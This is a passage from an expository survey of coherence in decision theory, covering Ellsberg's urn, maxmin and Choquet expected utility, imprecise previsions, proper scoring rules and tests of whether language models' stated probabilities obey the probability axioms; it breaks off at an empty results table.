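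The planner also has to carry out her plan. This is easy if she still uses the joint weights in the evening, because the same acts will still rank highest. If her evening preferences follow the 0.9 and 0.3 instead, she will want to abandon the plan, and must either resist or bind herself in advance. Schwarz discusses the principle that an agent must be able to rationally carry out any plan it can rationally choose. He describes a case where a predictor foresees the agent's choice and an attractive decision theory violates this principle.

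### Failures that no single decision reveals

If the forecaster's morning prices violate additivity, a bookmaker can exploit them that morning. He can exploit the difference between 0.5 and 0.6 only by trading with her both before and after she reads the barometer. Even trading at both times does not reveal some failures, because they concern what the agent would do in mutually exclusive situations.

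Catonini and Lanzani describe Larry, who wants to see the New Year's fireworks but doesn't know whether they are at the square, the marina or the park. He takes the first bus that comes, which is equally likely to go to any of the three places, wherever the fireworks are. Suppose he finds no fireworks there and is then two thirds confident of the square if he has ruled out the park, of the marina if he has ruled out the square, or of the park if he has ruled out the marina. In each case he would accept a bet that wins 1 if the place he favours is right and loses 1.5 if it is wrong, since he values it at 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1.5 = 1/6.

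Larry makes at most one such bet in an evening, and he may win it, so no bookmaker can guarantee him a loss. But suppose the fireworks are at the square. One bus in three takes him there, and he makes no bet. If he goes to the park first, he favours the square and wins 1. If he goes to the marina first, he favours the park and loses 1.5. On average he loses 1/6. The calculation is the same for the other two places, so over many such evenings he can expect to lose money wherever the fireworks are. If he had fixed a plan before the bus came, he could not have chosen all three bets, because that would have meant giving the square more weight than the marina, the marina more than the park, and the park more than the square.

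## Consistent rules of choice with no single probability behind them

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion that the bettor does not know. Someone will draw one ball, and she can choose between bets that pay 100 dollars or nothing:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (red) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B (black) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C (red or yellow) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
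| D (black or yellow) | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Many people choose bet A over bet B, and many choose bet D over bet C. Thirty balls win A, while anywhere from zero to sixty may win B. Sixty balls win D, while anywhere from thirty to ninety may win C.

No probability fits both choices. If she bets on the more probable event, taking A means that red is more probable than black. Taking D means that "black or yellow" is more probable than "red or yellow", so by additivity black is more probable than red. The conflict is in how she orders the events, so rescaling her numbers cannot remove it. She also violates Savage's P2, because C and D are A and B with 100 dollars added on yellow.

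Ellsberg (1961) nevertheless called such behaviour "deliberate and orderly" in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, and thought a simple rule could describe it. He offered the urn as a thought experiment. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reviews the later experiments, which found the same tendency in students, business owners, actuaries and executives. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson varied the share of red balls from 20% to 50%, and found the conflicting pair of choices most often when about a third of the balls were red.

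### The worst case over a set of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that the bettor has too little information to settle on one probability. She considers a set of them instead, and values each act at its lowest expected utility over the set. For the urn, the set could contain every probability that gives red one third:

| Event | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
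|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or black | 1/3 | 1 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If winning 100 dollars has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0, each bet is worth its lowest probability of winning. A is worth 1/3 and B is worth 0, so she takes A. D is worth 2/3 and C is worth 1/3, so she takes D.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this rule from axioms on preference, as Savage did for expected utility. The outcomes of their acts can be lotteries with known odds, so we can mix two acts state by state. For example, an equal mixture of B and a bet on yellow gives an even chance of the prize if the ball is black or yellow. In this setting, the usual counterpart of the sure-thing principle is the independence axiom. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers one act to another must keep that preference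 when we mix both acts with any third act in the same proportion.

The bettor breaks this axiom. She prefers A to B, but her preference reverses when each is mixed equally with a bet on yellow. The mixture with A is worth only 1/6, because there may be no yellow balls. The mixture with B is worth 1/3, because it gives an even chance of winning on any of the sixty balls, whatever their colours. Mixing B with the bet on yellow turns two bets with unknown odds into one with known odds. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the full axiom ignores this kind of hedging. They require independence only when the third act has the same outcome in every state, because such an act cannot hedge anything. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that an agent who is indifferent between two acts must like any mixture of them at least as much as either.

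Their other main axioms are familiar. The agent ranks all acts without cycles, its preferences have no sudden jumps, and it ranks one act at least as high as another if the first is at least as good in every state. They prove that preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when some utility function and some closed, convex set of probabilities represent them by the worst-case rule. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all acts.

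In 1961 Howard Raiffa objected with an example in which a coin toss decides which bet the bettor gets. One arrangement gives her A on heads and D on tails, and the other gives her B on heads and C on tails. If she prefers A to B and D to C, she should presumably prefer the first arrangement. But both give her the same even chance of 100 dollars, whatever the colour of the ball. A follower of Gilboa and Schmeidler can reply that the step from the separate bets to the coin toss is invalid because it relies on full independence. By the worst-case rule, both arrangements are worth 1/2 and she is indifferent. An experiment by Yoram Halevy lends Raiffa some indirect support. People who treated a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the single lottery it amounts to were typically also indifferent to ambiguity.

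The worst-case rule is also more pessimistic than the choices require. Siniscalchi's own shorter article, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, describes a variant that takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities. With three quarters of the weight on the lowest, B is worth 1/6 and C is worth 1/2, so the bettor still takes A and D. People do not always avoid unknown odds. Ellsberg thought many would rather bet on one colour from an urn with ten colours in unknown proportions than accept a known 10% chance, and later experiments found similar preferences for ambiguity when the chance of winning was small. The pure worst-case rule can't explain this, since it values the bet on the unknown urn at 0.

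### A measure without additivity

Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, gives the agent a capacity, which assigns each event a single number but need not be additive. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and every event gets at least as high a number as each of its parts. For the urn, the column of lowest probabilities in the table is one such capacity. It gives red 1/3, black and yellow 0 each, and "black or yellow" 2/3.

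To value an act with these numbers, Schmeidler uses a formula due to the mathematician Gustave Choquet. This is the method that Pruss recommended for people with inconsistent credences, in which the agent counts the lowest utility in full and multiplies each increase by its number for getting at least that much. Suppose an act has a utility of 9 on yellow, 6 on red and 3 on black. Its value is

3 + (6 − 3) × 1/3 + (9 − 6) × 0 = 4.

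The bettor has in effect given black a weight of 2/3, red 1/3 and yellow 0. These weights add up to 1, even though her capacities for the three colours add up to only 1/3. If we swap the outcomes on black and yellow, the value is still 4, but the weight of 2/3 moves to yellow. A state's weight therefore depends on how its outcome ranks among the act's outcomes.

Schmeidler's axiom behind the formula requires independence only among acts that are comonotonic with each other. Two acts are comonotonic if there is no pair of states where one act does better in the first state than in the second and the other does better in the second than in the first. The same weights apply to all the acts in such a group, so within it the agent behaves like an ordinary expected utility maximiser. The bet on red and the bet on yellow are not comonotonic, so the mixtures that reversed her preference do not violate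 the axiom.

For the urn, the two rules agree about every act. In the example above, the expected utility is lowest when all sixty balls are black, which gives 6 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 = 4. The general condition for agreement is that the capacity is convex, meaning that for any two events A and B, the capacity of "A or B" plus that of "A and B" is at least the sum of their separate capacities. The Choquet value then equals the lowest expected utility over all probabilities that give every event at least its capacity. But neither theory is a special case of the other. A capacity that is not convex can represent an agent that likes ambiguity, and the lowest probabilities from a set need not form a convex capacity.

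Both theorems rely on lotteries with known odds, which Savage had avoided. Gilboa later derived the Choquet rule without such lotteries, and Ozdenoren and his co-authors did the same for the worst-case rule.

### Buying prices and selling prices

The bettor would pay at most 1/3 for a one-unit bet on red, and nothing for a bet on black or for a bet on yellow. These prices add up to 1/3, although the three bets together are certain to return 1. The forecaster who would sell bets on rain and no rain for 0.8 in total was sure to lose, and the urn bettor seems to offer a bookmaker an even larger sure profit.

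The bookmaker can't make a sure profit this way, because the bettor doesn't sell at those prices. The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory in which an agent has two prices for each bet. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) defines the agent's lower prevision as the highest price at which it will buy, and its upper prevision as the lowest price at which it will sell. For the urn, these prices are the two columns of the table of probabilities. The bettor will sell a bet on black only for 2/3 or more, since all sixty of the balls that aren't red might be black. A bookmaker who buys bets on all three colours must therefore pay 1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 5/3, and gets back 1. Miranda (2012) explains that when the agent has a precise probability, the two prices are equal, and that shared price is the agent's fair price. The bettor has a fair price for red, but she neither buys nor sells a bet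 on black at prices between 0 and 2/3.

No combination of these trades can guarantee her a loss, because every trade she accepts has an expected gain of at least zero under any probability in her set, such as one third for each colour. Coherent prices prevent a Dutch book for much the same reason.

Walley says that buying prices that permit no such loss "avoid sure loss", and he reserves "coherent" for a stronger condition. Suppose someone else will pay 0.2 for a bet on black and 0.2 for a bet on yellow, but says she will pay at most 0.3 for a bet on "black or yellow". She may avoid sure loss, but her first two prices already commit her to paying 0.4 for the combination, so the 0.3 does not describe what she will do. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* recounts a theorem that buying prices are coherent in this sense exactly when each is the lowest expected value over some set of precise probabilities.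 The bettor's prices meet this condition. *Coherence without additivity* (2003) instead restricts which sets of bets count as Dutch books. Allowing only comonotonic bets leads to Choquet values in place of probabilities.

The guarantee is only that the bettor does no worse than by not trading at all, so she can still miss a better outcome. Suppose that A and D now pay only 99 dollars, that her utility is proportional to money, and that she makes both choices on the same draw. If she values each bet separately, A is worth 33 against 0 for B, and D is worth 66 against about 33 for C. She picks A and D and gets exactly 99 dollars whatever the colour, when B and C would have given her exactly 100. An expected utility maximiser with a single probability could never prefer both A to B and D to C with these payoffs. The bettor avoids the mistake if she values the two choices together as one plan.

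### Non-additive weights on ordinary beliefs

The weights implied by an agent's choices can fail to add up even when its beliefs do. Suppose a gambler gives each side of a fair coin a probability of one half, but values bets using Choquet's formula with the square of each probability. He values a one-unit bet on either heads or tails at 1/4, so his decision weights are not additive even though his credences are. Economists call such rules rank-dependent, because the weight on an outcome depends on how it ranks among the others.

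Squaring also produces a well-known conflict with expected utility, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. People first choose between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Some take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of five million in the second. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, expected utility requires 0.11 times the utility of one million to be greater than 0.10 times the utility of five million for the first choice, and less for the second.

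If the gambler gives the three amounts utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the certain million is worth 1 to him. The gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so he takes the million. In the second pair, the 11% chance is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and the 10% chance is worth 2 × 0.10² = 0.02, so he takes the 10% chance. He makes both choices without doubting any of the probabilities. *Comonotonic Independence*, by Wakker, Erev and Weber (1994), shows exactly where such rules differ from expected utility. Both satisfy independence for comonotonic acts, but only expected utility satisfies it for all acts.

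In 1992, Mark Machina and David Schmeidler described a broader class of agents, which they called probabilistically sophisticated. Such an agent has an ordinary probability and judges an act only by how probable it makes each outcome, but may rank the resulting lotteries by some rule other than expected utility. To characterise these agents, Machina and Schmeidler dropped P2 and strengthened P4. If two events cannot both happen and an agent would rather receive the better of two prizes on the first than on the second, the strengthened P4 requires that preference to hold whatever the two prizes are and whatever the acts pay elsewhere.

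This distinguishes the gambler from the urn bettor. Adding a prize on a third event never changes which of two events the gambler would rather bet on, because squaring probabilities preserves their order. Adding a prize on yellow does change the urn bettor's preference between red and black, so no increasing function of a probability could produce her capacity.

Even her choices do not prove that her credences are non-additive. Siniscalchi describes a model by Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji in which the agent assigns probabilities to the possible probabilities. Suppose someone thinks that the sixty balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal chances. She works out a bet's expected utility in each case, takes the square roots and averages them. The bet on red scores 0.58 and the bet on black 0.41, while "black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.79,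 so she takes A and D, like the bettor. Yet if asked how likely each colour was, she could sincerely answer one third for all three, which is also what her beliefs about the urn imply.

### Finding a probability without expected utility

People often violate expected utility, so a method that infers their probabilities by assuming they maximize it will fail for many of them. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, proposes using only the agent's preferences among bets that offer the same two prizes on different events. He keeps Savage's P4, on the size of the prize, and a version of P6, on dividing events finely. The agent must be able to rank these bets consistently, but may be unable to compare most other acts.

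Two weaker conditions replace the sure-thing principle. Under Certain Prize, the agent likes a bet no more than getting its better prize for certain, and no less than getting its worse prize for certain. Under Alternative Prize, making two bets also pay on the same separate event does not change which one the agent prefers. This applies the best-known condition on orderings directly to bets. Neth proves that exactly one probability then fits the agent's ranking of events, following Savage's proof from the ranking onwards.

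The theorem covers the gambler who squares his probabilities, and even people who choose plainly inferior lotteries. In a study by Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete, most subjects preferred a lottery with a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96 to a lottery with a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. The second is at least as likely as the first to pay any amount or more. Neth argues that these people still have probabilities, and that once we know those probabilities we can give useful advice.

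Neth's method does not cover the urn bettor, as he acknowledges. She violates Alternative Prize, because adding yellow to both bets reverses her preference between red and black. Neth shows that his conditions on preference are both necessary and sufficient for a ranking with the usual qualitative properties of probability, so weakening them further would not produce a probability for her. He suggests that anyone who thinks the conditions are rationally required can treat the theorem as an argument for probabilism. A defender of Ellsberg's choices would have to reject Alternative Prize. The difficulty Aumann raised about the man who bets on his wife's survival also applies to Neth's method.

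The agent may still have probabilities for some events. Kopylov (2003), in *Subjective Probabilities on "Small" Domains*, derives probabilities only for events that the agent treats as having definite odds. For the bettor, these would include red (1/3) and "black or yellow" (2/3), but not black alone.

### Reversed plans and unwanted information

The main argument against calling the bettor coherent concerns decisions over time. Machina and Siniscalchi describe a version of the urn in which she first learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she gets 100 dollars. If it isn't, she names red or black and wins 100 dollars if she is right. Before she learns anything, she can choose an even chance of 100 dollars instead.

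At the start, staying and naming black amounts to bet D and is worth 2/3. Staying and naming red amounts to bet C and is worth 1/3, and leaving is worth 1/2. Her best plan is therefore to stay and name black. Suppose she then learns that the ball isn't yellow, and updates every probability in her set by conditionalization. The probability of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and that of black between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so she abandons her plan and names red. If she had foreseen this, she would have valued staying at only 1/3 and left, even though at the start she preferred the plan of staying and naming black.

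She may also refuse free information. Suppose she cannot leave, but can name her colour either before or after hearing whether the ball is yellow. She values naming black beforehand at 2/3. If she waits, she will name red, which she now values at 1/3, so she would pay not to hear. An agent that conditionalizes a single probability never expects free information to make its choices worse.

A trader could make money from the reversal. Suppose the bettor owns bet C, on red or yellow. She will pay a dollar to swap it for D. If she then hears that the ball isn't yellow, she will pay another dollar to swap black for red, which leaves her two dollars worse off than if she had kept C. If the ball is yellow, C and D pay the same, so she is one dollar worse off.

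In one defense of such preferences, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider fix the order in which information will arrive and restrict the agent's set of probabilities so that plans and later choices agree. For example, if a fair coin decides which of Ellsberg's two choices the bettor will face, she can plan to take A in one and D in the other, and keep to that plan. But their condition excludes her set when she will learn whether the ball is yellow. The smallest set that contains hers and meets the condition includes a probability of 1 for red. With that set, she would value a bet on "black or yellow" at 0, although she knows that sixty of the ninety balls win. Machina and Siniscalchi note that consistency in every possible decision tree requires P2 for all events, which rules out Ellsberg's choices.

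Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff instead let later preferences depend on what the agent would have received if things had gone differently. When the bettor hears that the ball isn't yellow, she names black as planned, because yellow would have paid 100 dollars. If yellow would have paid nothing, she names red. Machina and Siniscalchi object that her attitude to ambiguity then depends on a prize she can no longer win, even though ambiguity is supposed to be about information.

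Siniscalchi proposes that the bettor should predict her later preferences and choose the best plan that she will carry out. She then leaves at the start and takes the even chance. This protects her from the trader, because she refuses the first swap if she foresees paying for the second. Truman Bewley's approach also blocks the trades. His agent prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set, so it has no preference between C and D and no reason to pay for a swap. The agent's preferences satisfy independence, but they leave both of Ellsberg's choices undecided.

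## Why a coherent agent may state probabilities that do not add up

The bettor at the urn has no single probability behind her choices, but an agent that has one and maximises expected utility under it can still state numbers that break the probability axioms. Stating a number is an act that may have consequences, such as a payment or a change in a listener's plans. An agent that chooses its words for their consequences will state the number it expects to have the best consequences, which may not be its credence.

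### Paying for an honest number

A scoring rule pays an agent according to its stated probability and what then happens. Under the quadratic rule, an agent that reports *r* for an event receives 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it does not. A higher report therefore earns more if the event happens and less if it doesn't. If the agent's probability is *p*, its expected payment is

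*p*(1 − (1 − *r*)²) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²).

As the reported probability *r* rises, the expected payment changes at the rate 2*p*(1 − *r*) − 2(1 − *p*)*r* = 2(*p* − *r*), so it is highest when *r* equals the agent's credence *p*. A risk-neutral agent cares only about the expected payment, so it does best by reporting its credence. This makes the rule proper. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, credit Glenn Brier with introducing proper scoring rules in 1950. De Finetti later discovered them independently.

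De Finetti also used the quadratic rule to argue for additivity without a bookmaker. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.6 for rain and 0.8 for no rain, and receives the payments for both reports. She gets 1.20 if it rains and 1.60 if it doesn't. If she had reported 0.4 and 0.6 instead, she would get 1.28 if it rains and 1.68 if it doesn't, which is 0.08 more in either case. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane give conditions under which other proper rules support the same argument. But the argument depends on her receiving both payments. If a draw decides which report the experimenter pays for, she receives only one of them, and the reports with the higher total may not earn her more.

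### Three reports of 0.40

Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and an agent gives each a probability of 1/3. The agent has no other money, and its utility is the logarithm of the payment it receives, so each doubling of the payment adds the same amount of utility. The experimenter applies the quadratic rule to each reported probability separately, then draws one of the three reports at random and pays for that one. The agent's expected utility is the average of the expected utilities from the three reports, so it can choose each report without considering the others.

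Since 1 − (1 − *r*)² = *r*(2 − *r*), its expected utility from a report of *r* is

1/3 × ln(*r*(2 − *r*)) + 2/3 × ln(1 − *r*²).

At the best report, a small change in *r* makes no difference, so

1/3 × 2(1 − *r*)/(*r*(2 − *r*)) = 2/3 × 2*r*/(1 − *r*²).

Multiplying out the fractions gives (1 − *r*)²(1 + *r*) = 2*r*²(2 − *r*), which simplifies to

1 − *r* − 5*r*² + 3*r*³ = 0.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.398. The three reports therefore add up to about 1.19, although the agent's credences add up to 1.

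| Report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Expected payment | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.889 | 0.778 | −0.274 |
| 0.398 | 0.637 | 0.842 | 0.774 | −0.265 |

The higher report costs the agent a little money on average but raises the smaller payment, which matters more to it. If the experimenter paid for all three reports, the agent would report 1/3 for each, because its total payment would then be as high as possible and the same whichever event happened.

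The agent's reports for each event and its opposite add up to 1, so comparing them would reveal nothing wrong. Under the quadratic rule, reporting *r* for an event leads to the same payments as reporting 1 − *r* for its opposite. The agent therefore reports 0.602 for the opposite of each event.

### Lindley's transformation

In 1982 the statistician Dennis Lindley studied what an agent's reports reveal under scoring rules in general. He assumed that the scores for different events are added together and that the agent's reports are sensible, meaning that no other reports would give a better total score in every outcome. He did not assume that the agent has a probability. For a wide class of rules, he showed that a known transformation turns sensible reports into probabilities.

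To apply his result to the agent above, we have to score its reports in utility rather than money. Let *u*₁(*r*) be the utility of a report if the event happens, and *u*₀(*r*) its utility if the event does not. Their slopes, *u*₁′ and *u*₀′, are the rates at which they change as *r* rises. The transformation is

*P*(*r*) = −*u*₀′(*r*) / (*u*₁′(*r*) − *u*₀′(*r*)).

It requires *u*₁ to rise smoothly and *u*₀ to fall smoothly, and the agent must have room to move its report in either direction.

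The agent's reports are sensible only if the transformed numbers, the *P* values, add up to exactly 1. To see why, suppose the agent raises all its reports at once, each by *t* / (*u*₁′ − *u*₀′), where *t* is tiny and *u*₁′ and *u*₀′ are evaluated at that report. Its total utility then changes by *t* × (1 − the sum of the *P* values), whichever event happens. The agent can therefore gain in every state by raising its reports if the sum is less than 1, or by lowering them if it is more than 1.

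For the agent with logarithmic utility, the formula becomes

*P*(*r*) = *r*²(2 − *r*) / (1 − *r* + *r*²).

For a report of 0.398, *P* equals 1/3, so the transformation recovers the agent's credences. For an honest report of 1/3, *P* equals 5/21, so the *P* values of three honest reports would add up to only 5/7. The additive reports are also dominated under this payment scheme. Whichever event happens, the agent's total utility is −0.823 with three reports of 1/3 and −0.795 with three reports of 0.398.

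An observer has to know the agent's utility to use the formula this way. Applied to the money payments alone, the formula gives *P*(*r*) = *r*, and the observer would conclude that the agent's credences add up to 1.19. Under some scoring rules, the probabilities also cannot be recovered from the reports. Suppose a rule pays *r* if the event happens and 1 − *r* if it does not. A risk-neutral agent then reports 0 for any event with a probability below one half, so it reports 0 for all three events. No transformation can recover 1/3 from those reports, because the agent would also report 0 for a probability of 0.1.

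### Correcting reports with dice

Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, found a way to correct people's reports without measuring their utilities. They asked the same people about events with known chances. If the agent above reports 0.398 both for a dice outcome with a chance of 1/3 and for rain, its probability of rain must be 1/3.

Offerman and colleagues' experiment had 93 subjects. The instructions, published as an appendix, describe 120 judgments. For the first 100, subjects saw a graph of a real share price from January to June and judged how likely it was that the price on 31 December fell in a marked range. The other 20 were about two ten-sided dice, with chances from 5% to 100%. The experimenters explained the quadratic rule with the example of snow in Amsterdam in March. If it had snowed in 35 of 100 years, someone who said 30% every year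 would score 770,000 points, and someone who said 35% would score 772,500.

In one treatment, the experimenters paid for a single judgment, drawn at random, and a perfect score was worth 20 euros. In another, they paid for all 120 judgments but scaled the payments so that the maximum total was again 20 euros. A risk-averse subject has less reason to distort her reports in the second treatment, because good and bad scores tend to offset each other. In a variant of this treatment, the experimenters asked subjects to report a "number" instead of a probability.

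The correction reduced the violations of additivity in the share-price judgments but did not eliminate them. Offerman and colleagues concluded that some violations were genuine and did not result from risk attitude.

Subjects also reported exactly one half for 15.3% of the dice questions, although the true chance was one half in only 5% of them. Expected utility with risk aversion cannot explain this, but a rank-dependent rule can. Under the quadratic rule, a report of one half earns 0.75 for certain, which appeals to someone who gives too little weight to the better outcome. The gambler who squares his probabilities would report one half for every chance between about 0.29 and 0.71. His reports for three events with a probability of 1/3 each would add up to 1.5. They could not be corrected using his answers to the dice questions, because he gives the same report for many different chances.

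Kothiyal and colleagues solve this by adding 1 to the payment whenever the event happens. The event then always brings the better outcome, so the weights no longer switch at one half. If the gambler's utility is proportional to money, he reports 1/9 for a chance of 1/3, and he gives that report for no other chance. Kothiyal and colleagues did not test the method in an experiment, and they leave open whether the corrected numbers measure only beliefs or also an attitude to unknown odds, like the urn bettor's.

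### A stake in the event

The agent may also gain or lose from the event itself. Suppose a forecaster's probability of rain is 0.6, and she owns part of an umbrella shop. She will have 3,000 dollars if it rains and 1,000 dollars if it doesn't, and her utility is again logarithmic. An extra dollar is then worth only a third as much to her in the rain. If the experimenter pays her about a dollar by the quadratic rule, her best report satisfies

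*r*/(1 − *r*) ≈ (0.6/0.4) × (1/3) = 0.5,

so she reports about 1/3 for rain and 2/3 for no rain. By underreporting rain, she earns more on dry days, when she needs the money.

These reports add up to 1, so a test of additivity would not detect the distortion. They also reverse the order of her credences. With more states, the same calculation also gives additive reports, with each state's probability weighted by the value of an extra dollar in that state.

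Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed such cases in the 1980s. De Finetti had assumed that utility is nearly proportional to money when payments are small. This is not enough for the forecaster, whose payments are already tiny compared with her wealth, because her wealth would also have to be independent of the event. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) likewise emphasises that utilities can affect reported probabilities through more than the payments for reporting them.

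Larger payments can make the distortion worse. If the agent with logarithmic utility had 100 dollars of its own, it would report about 0.334 for each of its three events when it could earn at most a dollar, and almost 0.40 when it could earn up to 10,000 dollars. *Eliciting beliefs* (2013) uses theory and an experiment to examine the effects of larger payments, stakes in the event and opportunities to hedge a prediction with a further action. It finds complex distortions and questions how well proper scoring rules can recover beliefs outside simple settings.

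### Paying with chances of a prize

An experimenter who knows the agent's utility function can design the payments around it. If the agent has logarithmic utility, the payment could be the exponential of the quadratic score. The agent's utility would then equal the score, and honest reporting would again be best. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout note that an observer who knows the utility function could also infer the agent's belief from an ordinary report. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* points out that if the agent distorts probabilities when it chooses, even a tailored rule elicits its decision weights instead of its credences. To recover the credences, the observer must also know how the agent weights probabilities.

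Sandroni and Shmaya describe a method that works without this knowledge. The experimenter offers a larger and a smaller prize, and uses a proper score to set the chance of the larger one. An agent that reports *r* wins the larger prize with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't. Its chance of winning the larger prize is highest when *r* equals *p*, its probability for the event. An expected utility maximiser that prefers the larger prize wants to maximise this chance, whatever its attitude to risk. The agent with probabilities of 1/3 would report 1/3. But the forecaster with the umbrella shop would still report too low a probability of rain, because the larger prize is worth more to her on a dry day.

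The method works less well in practice. In an experiment with 299 participants, experimenters told people the exact chance of an event and then asked them to report it, rewarding them with chances to win a prize. When the chance was not one half, 41% of reports from participants with detailed information about the incentives were off by more than 0.05, compared with 15% from participants without it. Honest reports gave everyone the best chance of winning, so the detailed information seems to have led some people to misreport.

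People may also answer well without payment. *Belief elicitation* compares unpaid answers with five paid methods in a simple two-player game. The unpaid answers were as accurate and as close to additive as the paid ones, though the paid ones better predicted participants' own play. Correcting for risk aversion made the answers paid by scoring rules more additive. In *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) found that subjects tended to report their true beliefs under the quadratic rule and also judged well for a flat fee.

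### When the agent's incentives are unknown

Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2007) complain that empirical researchers often ignore the need to adjust reports, or make strong assumptions to avoid it. Even when the payment is well designed, the agent may care about other things too. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, discuss evidence that people prefer bets on their own ability to equivalent random bets, which can distort their reports about how well they will do. A forecaster might also say 0.8 for rain because she wants her listeners to take umbrellas, then give her honest 0.4 for no rain when someone asks about a picnic.

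If nothing depends on the report, the agent has no reason to prefer one number to another. Both slopes in Lindley's formula are then zero, and *P*(*r*) becomes 0/0. Telling a language model how an experimenter will score its answers may not change this, since the model may not choose its answers to improve its score.

The dice method can still help, because the observer doesn't need to know what the agent gains. But it works only if the agent has the same incentives when answering about the dice as about the rain. The forecaster with the umbrella shop has no stake in the dice, so she would report their chances almost exactly, and an observer who relied on those answers would wrongly accept her stated 1/3 for rain as her credence.

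## Testing a language model's stated probabilities against the axioms

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro how likely China was to blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and got 35%. In a separate conversation, they asked how likely China was not to do so, and got 88%. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 123%.

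In most tests of this kind, the researcher asks for several related probabilities, each in its own conversation so that the model cannot see its other answers, and checks them against an identity that the probability axioms require. The residual is the amount by which the answers miss the identity, here 0.23. The researcher can calculate it without knowing what China will do or what the model would gain from one answer rather than another.

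A residual can have several causes. The model may give a different number each time it is asked. Its numbers may be on the wrong scale, which an increasing function could correct, or they may rank events in an order that no increasing function could make coherent. The model may have formed a different belief in each conversation, each coherent on its own. Or it may have read one of the questions differently from how the researcher intended.

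### Answers pulled towards one half

An early test came from Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of LLaMA 2 about 24 pairs of events, half of them about the weather in England and half about politics. For each pair they asked about the events separately and in combinations such as "A and B" and "A or B". Two of the identities they could check were

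P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

and

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The residuals grew as an identity's positive terms outnumbered its negative terms by more, as they do in experiments on people. The first identity has two positive and two negative terms, and the second has one more positive term than negative.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory of human judgment. A person has a coherent underlying probability θ, draws *N* samples from it, and combines them with a prior expectation that favours middling values. If β is the strength of that expectation, the average answer is

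(*N*θ + β)/(*N* + 2β).

With *N* = 8 and β = 1, for example, the average answer is 0.8θ + 0.1. Each positive term in an identity then adds 0.1 and each negative term subtracts 0.1, so the first identity above still gives 0 on average and the second gives 0.1. This would be a failure of scale, since subtracting 0.1 from the average answers and dividing by 0.8 would recover the coherent probabilities.

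The explanation is a conjecture, and a rival theory in which noise corrupts the samples fits the answers about as well. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would also produce the pattern, and no rescaling could recover any beliefs from its answers. Its residuals would be 0.5 for identities with one extra positive term and 1 for identities with two.

Shrinkage towards one half also passes the simplest test, which is whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. If θ is 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for no rain, the average answers are 0.34 and 0.66. But the same shrinkage would give three exclusive events that cover every possibility a total of 1.1, so checking only events and their opposites can miss the failure.

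### A cause inferred from evidence

The models that Zhu and Griffiths tested are several generations old. In October 2026, Potash tested whether seven recent models' stated probabilities obey the law of total probability when it is applied to a cause that the model has to infer. The study is a single-author preprint with small samples.

In one of its items, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the prompt includes their track records. The model has to say how likely the plant is to close. In separate conversations, it says how likely one source is to be careful, how likely it is to be careless, and how likely closure would be in each case. The correct answers fit together:

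0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Other items involve a fault in a machine or a claim with several parts. Some prompts state every probability, and others use words such as "usually".

Potash compares the model's direct answer with the probability calculated from its answers to the component questions, and measures the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Near one half, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. A model that gave closure a probability of 0.35 and answered the other questions correctly would have a gap of about 0.2. Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts, including 90 items for this identity.

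| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Mean error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
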